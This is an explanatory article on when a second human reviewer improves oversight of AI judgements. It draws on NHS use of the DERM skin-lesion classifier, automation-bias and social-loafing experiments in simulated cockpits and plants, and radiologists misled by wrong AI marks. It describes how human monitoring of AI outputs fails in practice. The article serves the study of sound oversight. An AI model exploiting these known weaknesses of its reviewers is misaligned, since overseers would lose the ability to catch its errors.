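# When a second human should verify an AI's judgement: evidence and rules from medicine, policing and public decisions

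## What it means for a person to verify an AI's judgement

Human verification of an AI's judgement means that a person reviews a case the AI has judged and has the power to change the AI's conclusion. The case may involve a medical scan, a face match, an insurance claim or an application for benefits. Many laws and professional guidelines require this review to protect against the AI's errors, and usually call it human oversight or a "human in the loop". Arrangements vary widely in whether the review happens before or after the AI's output takes effect, whether the reviewer knows what the AI concluded, and whether a colleague checks the case again.

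How many errors a review catches depends on those details. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

### A mole that the AI labels benign

In England, a family doctor who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent hospital pathway. At a growing number of hospitals, a photographer or healthcare assistant then takes a magnified picture of the mole with a smartphone, and DERM, a system made by the London company Skin Analytics, classifies it. If DERM labels the mole as cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If DERM labels it benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to keep watching the mole (NHS England, *AI based skin lesion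 analysis technology*), so a cancer wrongly labelled benign may be left to grow.

The hospital can discharge the patient on the "benign" label alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reported in October that all 18 hospital trusts in the region would start using DERM in the autumn, and that patients could be discharged before any dermatologist saw them. The hospital can instead have a dermatologist look at each case labelled benign before discharge, which the NHS calls a "second read". NHS England advises hospitals to consider second reads when they first introduce DERM and to drop them once they are confident in how the system works locally. For patients with black or brown skin, it recommends a second read throughout the three years in which the NHS is gathering evidence.

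A more cautious hospital could add another dermatologist to review the cases the first had agreed to discharge. NHS England's guidance does not include this step. In the last arrangement, the AI replaces one of the two doctors who would otherwise read every case. Breast screening is the main example. As with the second read, this leaves one person and one AI, but the person reads every case from the beginning, whereas DERM's second reader sees only the cases that DERM has cleared.

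### Which human is the second one

A single human check means that one person reviews the AI's output before it takes effect, and a two-person check means that two people do. The phrase "second human" fits either, which causes much confusion. If the AI counts as the first judge, the second is whoever checks its judgement. DERM's second reader, the only dermatologist to have looked at the case, is "second" in this sense. But if a professional has already used the AI and accepted its output, the second human is another person, who checks the conclusion the professional reached with the AI.

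*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from radiology to distinguish doing a task with AI from overseeing it. Software marks regions of a head scan that may show bleeding and gives a probability, a radiologist uses the marks to make a diagnosis, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The paper places the radiologist in the "task layer" and the senior colleague in the "oversight layer". These roles depend on how the work is divided, so a radiologist who corrects a report drafted by the AI counts as an overseer. A two-person check has to happen before treatment begins, so a senior colleague who audits last month's diagnoses has not performed one, though her audit may improve next month's diagnoses.

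### When a look counts as a check

A person can be assigned to review an AI's output at the right point in a process and still not verify it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls oversight meaningful when the person's involvement improves the decisions, and effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. If the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, in the north of England, deployed in 2017 to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score. When people rely on a system this heavily, the EDPS says its owner should presume that it is operating on its own.

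Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of one's own search and judgement. It leads to two kinds of error. In the head scan example, the radiologist makes a commission error if the software marks a harmless shadow as a bleed and she follows it, treating the patient for a bleed. She makes an omission error if she misses a real bleed because the software did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found both kinds of error wherever decision aids are imperfect. They also found that complacency, a drop in attention when an automated task competes with other work, affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

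To do better, a reviewer needs the right equipment and working conditions. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a forum of data protection authorities, resolved that an overseer must have access to all the information relevant to the decision, and added that oversight cannot make up for a badly designed system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account by Sterz and colleagues in which overseers are effective only if they have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, are in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for instance) and are motivated to do the job properly. These conditions can be hard to meet. Faas and colleagues asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's marking of student tests, and gave them 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer.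 Many participants tried to check every answer anyway, and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous

How much checking an AI needs depends on how its output is used. An assistive AI gives information or advice to a professional, who makes the decision. When an AI is autonomous, its output takes effect without a professional reviewing that case first. The same DERM software is autonomous in the hospital that discharges patients based on its label, but not in the hospital where a professional does a second read.

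The American Medical Association (AMA) draws the lines differently. It maintains the set of codes, known as CPT, with which American doctors report their services, and it has to say for each code what the software contributes. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the association's panel revised in May 2026, has three classes:

- Assistive software provides clinically relevant data without deriving a score, index or classification from them, and draws no conclusions. A doctor or other qualified professional must interpret the data and report on them.
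- Augmentative software derives something that differs in kind from its input, such as a risk score, and the result must contribute to the patient's management. It still offers no independent interpretation.
- Autonomous software derives such measures and also interprets them, without a professional's concurrent involvement. Its output should establish a definitive diagnosis, or recommend or start a particular treatment or other step.

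The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, in the edition before the revision, gave an example of each class: software that assesses an electrocardiogram for the risk of heart dysfunction, software that estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries, and software that reads images of the retina. The distinction between the first two classes had caused the most difficulty, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The panel has now accepted 43 codes under the scheme, up from one AI code in 2021.

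The AMA's autonomous class has three levels, and the lowest still includes a human check. At Level I, the software makes a recommendation that a professional must implement or reject. At Level II, the software is about to act, and someone has a reasonable opportunity to stop it, for example after an alert. At Level III, the software itself starts the action, which continues unless a professional intervenes. A product can therefore be autonomous by the AMA's definition even if a doctor decides every case. Level II is harder to classify, because whether anyone has verified the output depends on whether anyone read the alert.

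### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose that a share e of an AI's outputs is wrong. A first reviewer catches a share c1 of the wrong ones. A second reviewer catches a share c2 of the wrong ones that the first has missed. The share of outputs still wrong at the end is

e(1 − c1)(1 − c2)

A second reviewer catches fewer of the remaining errors if she shares the first reviewer's blind spots. In a hypothetical example, an AI produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. The first reviewer catches 60% of the errors, leaving 80. If the second reviewer is equally good and her misses are independent of the first reviewer's, she catches 48 of those 80, leaving 32. If she has the same blind spots and catches only 20% of the 80, she removes 16 errors and leaves 64.

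The two versions of the second reviewer could have identical records, each finding 120 of the 200 errors when working alone. In the independent case, the first reviewer also finds 72 of those errors and 48 are new. In the other case, 104 are duplicates and 16 are new. At the extremes, the second reviewer could add nothing or find every error the first missed. Measuring c2 therefore requires testing both reviewers on the same cases, because their separate results don't show how much they overlap.

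The same reasoning applies to the first human, because the AI also has blind spots. The real figures for DERM are its sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test finds, and its specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, if DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95% for cancer, a professional's review could raise it to around 98%. DERM would then miss five of every 100 cancers and the reviewer would catch three of those five, so c1 is about 60%.

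This is lower than one might expect. Marsden and colleagues' 2024 study, which NICE reviewed, found that dermatologists working from photographs had a sensitivity of 97%. If their misses were independent of DERM's, they would catch nearly all of the five, and the combined sensitivity would exceed 99%. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different sources and the 97% has a wide margin of error (88.7% to 99.5%). Still, it suggests either that the lesions the software misses tend to be hard for dermatologists too, or that reviewers defer to the software's label. These two explanations call for different remedies, but the figures are not enough to tell which is right.

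An independent check, also called a blind check, prevents deference because the reviewer does not know the earlier judgement. Under the heading "4 eyes principle", the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes independent oversight by more than one person for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. A separate European rule requires two people for certain biometric matches. But a blind check only stops one reviewer from influencing the other. Two dermatologists with the same training who look at the same blurred photograph may still miss the same melanoma. To make their errors independent as well, a hospital may need to give the second reviewer different information or choose one with a different background.

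A pair can also do worse than the formula predicts through social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task because someone else shares responsibility for it. This lowers c1 as well as c2, since the first reviewer knows that a second will follow. Experiments on pairs of checkers have measured how much of the expected gain remains.

### Wrong reversals, and who settles them

So far, the reviewers in the invented example have only corrected mistakes, but reviewers also make them. If the independent second reviewer wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, she spoils 98 of them while catching only 48 errors. The second check then increases the number of wrong outputs, even though she is right about 99% of the correct ones. This happens because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones, and the imbalance grows as the AI improves.

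This is why it matters to have arbitration, a set procedure for settling disagreements between judges, whether human or AI. Without one, the outcome depends on a default, such as accepting the last reviewer's word or the more cautious answer. In the example, the second reviewer has objected to 146 outputs, 48 rightly and 98 wrongly. Suppose a third person examines only those 146 and gets 90% of them right (another invented figure). The arbiter would keep about 43 of the corrections and about 10 of the wrong reversals. The second check would then do much more good than harm, but it would require 146 extra reviews. The arbiter could not fix the 32 errors that both reviewers passed, because nobody disagreed about them.

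The EDPS lists a documented way to resolve disagreements between two human overseers, or between a person and an AI system that reports high confidence in its answer, with escalation to senior management where necessary. It also wants organisations to record how often their operators agree. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a second reviewer contributes to the decision or just signs it off.

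DERM's early use in England is an example of reversals and arbitration. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers two versions of the software used at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk in 2021 and 2022. A consultant dermatologist reviewed every case that DERM had marked for discharge. If the consultant disagreed with DERM, the case went to a hospital dermatologist, who had the same smartphone pictures and sometimes better ones.

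| DERM version and hospital | AI clearances that the reader reviewed | Reader overturned | Hospital dermatologist then discharged | Cancers among overturned cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Birmingham | 1,393 | 502 | 197 | 11 |
| A, West Suffolk | 168 | 81 | 9 | 1 |
| B, Birmingham | 1,486 | 588 | 232 | 0 |
| B, West Suffolk | 297 | 146 | 38 | 0 |

The readers overturned 1,317 of 3,344 clearances, or 39%, and those cases contained 12 cancers. In 476 of the overturned cases, the hospital dermatologist agreed with the AI and discharged the patient. The other reversals that found no cancer were not all false alarms, because some of the lesions that DERM cleared were pre-cancerous or otherwise worth treating. At Birmingham, version B labelled 97 of 770 lesions that merited referral as benign, though none of the 97 was a cancer. The EDPS regards a system that needs frequent human intervention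 to work properly as unfit for use. A 39% reversal rate would seem to fail that standard, but it includes reversals that were not needed.

Several of the study's authors worked for Skin Analytics, and the second readers also worked with the company. In a published *Response* to critics, the team conceded that cases dropping out of the analysis had caused some bias (attrition bias), but held that it did not substantially undermine the results. More fundamentally, a cancer that both DERM and the reader missed would be discovered only if the patient returned. Thomas and colleagues knew of no such patient, but some of the cases were only months old at the time.

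### When a check is worth making

A further check is worth making when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs, and its costs include its own mistakes. Let H be the harm from an error that stands, R the harm from a wrong reversal, f the share of correct outputs that end up wrongly overturned after any arbitration, and k the cost of the check per output. In common units, a second reviewer is worth having if

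e(1 − c1)c2H > k + (1 − e)fR

For the first reviewer, the left side is simply e × c1 × H, and k and f are that reviewer's own.

In the invented example, with no arbiter and an unpaid reviewer, the condition is 48H > 98R, so an uncorrected error must be at least twice as harmful as a wrong reversal. If the second reviewer shares the first's blind spots, it must be six times as harmful. With the arbiter, an uncorrected error can be less than a quarter as harmful as a wrong reversal and still meet the condition.

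For a mole, H is very large compared with R, since a missed melanoma can kill and a wrong reversal usually means an unnecessary appointment. The argument against the check comes from k. NICE's committee cited a 2021 report that counted 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 vacancies in the NHS in England, so each hour spent rereading the AI's clearances is an hour not spent on other patients. With version A of DERM, the readers reviewed about 130 clearances for every cancer they found. With version B, they reviewed 1,783 and found none, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one cancer in 600 clearances.

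Evidence of this kind is the best argument for NHS England's staged approach, in which hospitals start with a human read and may later remove it. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, NHS England's updated guidance of December 2025 recommended that hospitals move to autonomous use once they have that local confidence. The exception for black and brown skin follows from the same inequality. NICE's *Recommendations* make a professional's review for these patients a condition of using DERM. The small amount of data on them looks good, but Thomas and colleagues had a final diagnosis for only 94 lesions in patients with the two darkest skin types, and just one was a basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. Nobody yet knows e with any precision for these patients, and the second read is one of the few ways to measure it.

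## Cockpit crews and control rooms: do two people catch more machine errors than one?

In the 1990s psychologists began testing how much a second person helps in monitoring automated systems, first with flight simulators and later with simulated chemical plants. Pairs have generally caught no more machine errors than individuals, though in some experiments the second person had little chance to help.

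### One person with an automated aid

*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report on a research programme for NASA, begins with people working alone. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target, and pressed one button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map and others when gauges moved into a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

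The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of these six on average, whereas students without it missed only 0.18. On another six events the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Almost a quarter of them followed it all six times. In the terms of the formula for a second check, a lone student caught 59% of the aid's silent failures and 35% of its wrong instructions, with the correct information on the same screen. (Skitka's discussion puts accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but the students' total scores agree with the mean of 2.44 misses.)

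Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it, because the aid was right about 88 of them. Students did worse with the aid on the few events where it failed, which are the ones a human check is meant to catch.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. This looks a lot like social loafing, with people relying on a machine instead of a colleague to take care of things.

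### Adding a co-pilot

For her next experiment, Skitka recruited 144 students and had 48 fly alone and 96 in pairs. The pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the display and also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which simulated a real co-pilot's other duties.

Skitka tested two more remedies at the same time. Some crews were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, others were told that they must, and a third group was given the same order along with an explanation of omission and commission errors. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions.

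Across all these groups, crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each kind. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure. Neither did the order to verify or the "Verify" prompt. The explanation of automation bias reduced commission errors, which averaged 2.59 in that group, against 3.84 with the standard instructions and 3.31 with the bare order to verify. It didn't reduce omission errors, probably because a silent failure gives people no occasion to remember the warning, as a wrong instruction does. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the experiment in 2000.

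This null result is good evidence against the full benefit of an independent second check, but it does not rule out a small benefit. Skitka's report gives no separate averages for individuals and pairs, so this conclusion rests on a rough calculation. If one person misses an average of 1.85 of six events, two people whose misses were independent would both miss only about 0.6, which is 1.3 fewer. With 48 crews of each size and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large, but it could easily have missed a difference of half an error.

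The co-pilots also could not check independently. A gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds. In that time a co-pilot had to look up from her arithmetic, notice the gauge and convince the pilot, because she could not press the button herself. Real co-pilots are busy too, so the set-up is reasonably fair to aviation. But a busy assistant does a very different job from the second radiologist in breast screening, who works through the evidence and records her own answer.

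The use of students is an obvious weakness of this research. Skitka's collaborator Kathleen Mosier ran a parallel study with professional pilots, published with colleagues in 2001, and automation bias persisted. Every crew had two pilots, so the study showed that two trained pilots can make these errors together. But as Skitka acknowledges, it had no one-person group for comparison, so it could not show how many more errors a pilot working alone would have made.

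In tests before the 2001 study, nearly all pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although they said that such a message would not be enough on its own, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. In the 2001 study, two-person crews had these false memories too. A second pilot's agreement is a weak safeguard if both pilots remember warning signs that neither saw.

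### Half of the expected gain

Skitka counted errors, so she could not tell whether the pairs had checked less or had checked and still missed things. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey counted the checks themselves in a Berlin study, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another and announced its next action. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to click on two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure, and the computer logged every click.

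Half of the participants worked alone. The others believed they shared the monitoring, but not the other tasks, with a partner behind a partition. The researchers told them that only the team's result would count, and that if either partner checked a diagnosis, it would count as checked for both. There were 144 diagnoses to check in 48 minutes.

| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, of 144 |
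|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| The two partners combined | 125 |
| Two independent people, each at the solo rate (calculated) | 137 |

The last row is calculated from the first. A person working alone skipped about 22% of the diagnoses. If two such people skipped diagnoses independently, about 5% would be skipped by both, and together they would check 137, which is 25 more than one person. The second person actually added 13 checks, about half that number. This increase was not statistically significant, but with so few participants, that is weak evidence that the true gain is zero.

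The figures also help to explain where the other half went. Two people who each check 85 diagnoses at random would cover about 120 between them, and the real pairs covered 125, so they were not wasting effort by checking the same diagnoses. Each partner checked less, which points to social loafing rather than shared blind spots.

Pairs outperformed individuals for about the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked more and people with partners checked less, until the pairs' advantage had almost disappeared. A short trial of a two-person check could therefore make it look more effective than it is.

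The automation in this experiment never failed, so Cymek and colleagues measured checks rather than errors caught. In an earlier study from the same group, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel gave 46 participants a similar task and made the automation fail without warning. People who believed they had a partner checked less and were more likely to miss the failures. In two further experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek found that people with a partner caught 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and that the two partners together did no better than one person.

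### How much loafing cancels a second person

It may seem odd that a 25% drop in each person's performance could cancel the contribution of an entire extra person. Whether it does depends on how good one person is to begin with. Suppose that someone working alone catches a share d of the errors, and that each member of a pair catches a smaller share x. If their misses are independent, the pair catches 1 − (1 − x)², which is no better than one person when

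x = 1 − √(1 − d)

If a lone checker catches half of the errors, each partner's performance has to fall by 41% before the pair catches no more than one person working alone. The fall needed is 24% if a lone checker catches 90% of errors, and 9% if a lone checker catches 99%. A smaller fall therefore cancels the benefit of pairing when individuals are already careful, which is also when a second check has the fewest errors left to find.

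The political scientist Scott Sagan had already warned about this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11, 2001, attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites, but Sagan argued that this could make the sites less secure. Engineers improve reliability through redundancy, adding spare components that can take over if one fails. If each of two independent brake circuits fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. That calculation may not hold for guards, because they know about each other and so may not act independently.

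Besides this "social shirking", Sagan described two other ways in which redundancy can backfire, in passages quoted by Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An added component can make all the others fail. An extra aircraft engine, for example, makes it more likely that one will explode and destroy the rest, which is one reason Boeing gave its 777 only two. People may also take greater risks because they have a backup. Sagan's example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold changed their minds when an official reminded them that the rocket joint had a second seal, but the cold had affected both seals. An office could make the same mistake if it gave its AI harder cases because it had added a second reviewer.

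Sagan illustrated shirking with a lone guard who is 75% effective and colleagues who each become 15 percentage points less effective with every guard added. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply in the same journal, pointed out that the conclusion depends heavily on this choice. He tried versions in which each new guard instead reduces everyone's current effectiveness by 15% or by 5%. Worked out for small groups, and counting the group as successful if any one guard succeeds, the three assumptions give:

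| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn noted that nobody had public data on which column is closest to the truth. This matters less for a two-person check, because the second guard helps in every column. Sagan's numbers are a reason not to add a third guard or more. Even with those extra guards, shirking may waste people without making security worse. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument. Shirking made the simulated guard force inefficient, but security fell because the chance of hiring an infiltrator grew. The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, not how guards behave.

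Bunn also mentioned that people who handle nuclear weapons routinely work under a two-person rule so that no one can do anything catastrophic alone. This can work even if the second person is no better than the first at spotting errors. The rule is therefore a reason to require two people where one of them might be corrupt, but it doesn't suggest that a second person would improve diagnoses.

### Feedback, blinding and working apart

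If partners loaf because nobody will know who did the checking, making each person's work identifiable should help. Cymek's 2018 experiments included pairs who expected individual feedback. Each member checked about as much, and found about as many failures, as a person working alone, and together the pairs found more. Manzey and colleagues had also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

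This is the most encouraging result in the Berlin research, but two other studies suggest that not every form of pressure works. Mosier and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had suggested from company reports. Performance incentives made no difference, and people corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra effort.

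These results can be reconciled. A person working alone already knows that she is responsible for any miss, so telling her that she is accountable adds little. When two people share a joint score, individual feedback restores the sense of responsibility that sharing had removed. If this is right, feedback can make a pair perform as well as two people working separately, but we shouldn't expect it to remove the automation bias that each would have had alone.

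It also means an organisation has to know what each checker did. A record of how often two reviewers agree, which the EDPS wants organisations to keep, is not enough, because two people who both skip a check will agree perfectly. Test cases with known answers would distinguish reviewers who check from those who don't. Bunn proposed a similar test for nuclear guards, using mock attacks on forces of different sizes, though he expected guards to shirk less when they know they are being tested.

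A checker's effort also depends on what she knows about the person who checked before her. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarises a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which people inspected the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second inspectors saw that the first made almost no errors, they checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone. This was understandable, since most of their checks would have found nothing. Hiding the first inspector's verdicts keeps the second from learning during the work that a check is probably pointless, but in a real workplace it can't hide a colleague's reputation.

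Talking to the other checker also seems to make checking less accurate. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, put 198 people into pairs and asked them to spot misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Everyone worked in pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether either method beats one person checking alone. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match one piece of information against another than when they had to analyse and combine several. Verifying an AI's judgement often involves this harder kind of check.

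### When the first inspector is a robot

In all these pairs, both checkers were human. The Berlin group then gave the first inspection to a robot, so a single human was checking a machine's work. In *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The others watched a robot arm photograph some boards, then received images on which it seemed to have marked the defects, although the researchers had supplied the marks. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked.

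The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could see how much of each board they had looked at and for how long. The two groups spent a similar amount of time looking, and everyone uncovered about 90% of the boards' surface and said they had worked hard. Yet people working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five defects (missing 15%), while people working after the robot found 3.30 (missing 34%).

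The paper suggests that people kept moving the square across the board as usual but paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, a manager who monitored reviewers by the time they spent on each case would have noticed nothing wrong. The evidence is fairly thin, because the sample was small and the difference passes the usual statistical threshold only in a one-sided test, though the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference.

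We cannot tell from DERM's figures whether its second readers miss cancers because the lesions are hard to identify or because the readers defer to the label. In the circuit-board test, both groups faced the same five defects, so difficulty cannot explain the gap between them. People missed more defects because they knew a reliable machine had already checked the boards.

The robot and a human together still found far more defects than a human alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If participants left those marks in place, each human-robot pair found about 94, whereas a person working alone found about 77, or 80%. The loss was in how many defects the human added to the robot's total, and it would matter most where the few remaining defects are dangerous.

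### From simulators to professional work

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, looked for every quantitative study of the question outside healthcare and found only nine: two from aviation, three on chemical manufacturing and four psychology experiments on proofreading or visual search. Two people did not detect more errors than one in any of them. This is only partly independent confirmation, since the aviation and chemical studies are probably much the same ones described above. Mosier's study also had no solo pilots, and most of the nine studies were of only fair quality.

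The numbers should not be applied to a hospital or a police force. A student who misses a red gauge loses nothing, but a pilot or a radiologist may lose a licence for a similar mistake. Real crews also have training and established ways of challenging each other, while the Berlin participants were not allowed to talk. These differences suggest that professionals should loaf less.

Other differences suggest that professionals may loaf more than the people in these experiments. The aid in Skitka's experiments failed on 12 of every 100 events, and people using systems that fail far less often get fewer reminders to stay alert. The Berlin sessions lasted about an hour, whereas professionals may use a system for years. People in a laboratory also tend to assume that someone is watching, which discourages loafing, and *Lean back or lean in?* raises the possibility that the effect is larger in real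 workplaces. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that expertise offers little protection. The direction of the effect probably carries over to real workplaces, but these experiments can't show whether a second professional would add a tenth of the expected gain or nearly all of it.

The best evidence from real work comes from nurses double-checking medicines, although they check a colleague, not a machine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most cases the first nurse's words or actions had already influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. An earlier systematic review, summarised in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found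 too little evidence to say whether double-checking medicines is better than single-checking. Most of the studies it covered had not established whether the checks were independent.

A hospital that wants an independent check therefore has to specify the steps. The 2026 review recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order herself, and see the first nurse's check only after finishing her own. The equivalent for an AI's judgement would be to give the second person the scan or the application without the AI's conclusion or her colleague's. This takes more work than asking her to confirm an answer, because she has to repeat the whole task.

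## Doctors given wrong AI advice, and what reduces the harm

Researchers can test how well doctors catch an AI's errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice and seeing how often they follow it. This gives an estimate of c1, the share of wrong outputs that a first reviewer catches, for people with years of training in the task. In most of these experiments, doctors see the AI's answer before settling on their own, so their check is not independent.

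### Wrong scores on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists also saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

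| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists when the AI's suggestion was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right. Even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. This group had over 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which could lead to unnecessary tests in a clinic.

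These percentages are not estimates of what happens in practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, points out that the system was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The direction in which these differences bias the results is hard to judge. Radiologists who met so many errors had more reason to be suspicious than they would with a reliable system, but less reason to be careful because no patients were affected. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares good advice with bad and can't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

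### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, recruited ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same ones with commercial AI software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's mistakes: 14 cancers that it missed and 14 mammograms without cancer on which it marked something.

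On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. A typical reader found about ten of the cancers alone and five or six with the AI. As in the circuit-board test, the cases were the same with and without the machine, so difficulty cannot explain the additional omission errors.

On cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% alone to 39% with the AI, whereas automation bias would have lowered it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the software had placed three marks. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when they read it alone, but only two did with the AI. The marks had suspicion scores of just 10% and 35%, and these low scores may have reassured readers about areas that would otherwise have worried them.

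The order of the readings could also explain both results. Everyone read without the AI first, and if readers were less inclined to recall women in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The design can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order.

Eye-tracking gives some support to the idea that the AI changed how readers searched. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. Hall (2026) found in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that correct suggestions did not alter fixations. However, a 6% fall in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain why readers missed twice as many cancers. Some readers may have looked at the right place and dismissed what they saw because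 the AI had not marked it.

Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers may dismiss false marks. This would slow reading, because the median reading time was 25 seconds for a mammogram without marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more. The study was small and tested only one product, and the readers had little experience of AI.

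False marks can still mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans for bulging arteries, with and without an AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time in both cases. An expert can inspect a marked spot and decide that it is harmless, but when the AI misses something, she has no particular spot to inspect.

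Replacing the AI with a human colleague would not remove the problem. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly when the wrong first opinion came from an AI instead of a person. A second reader who knows a colleague's conclusion may therefore defer to it at least as readily as to an AI's.

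### Advice from language models

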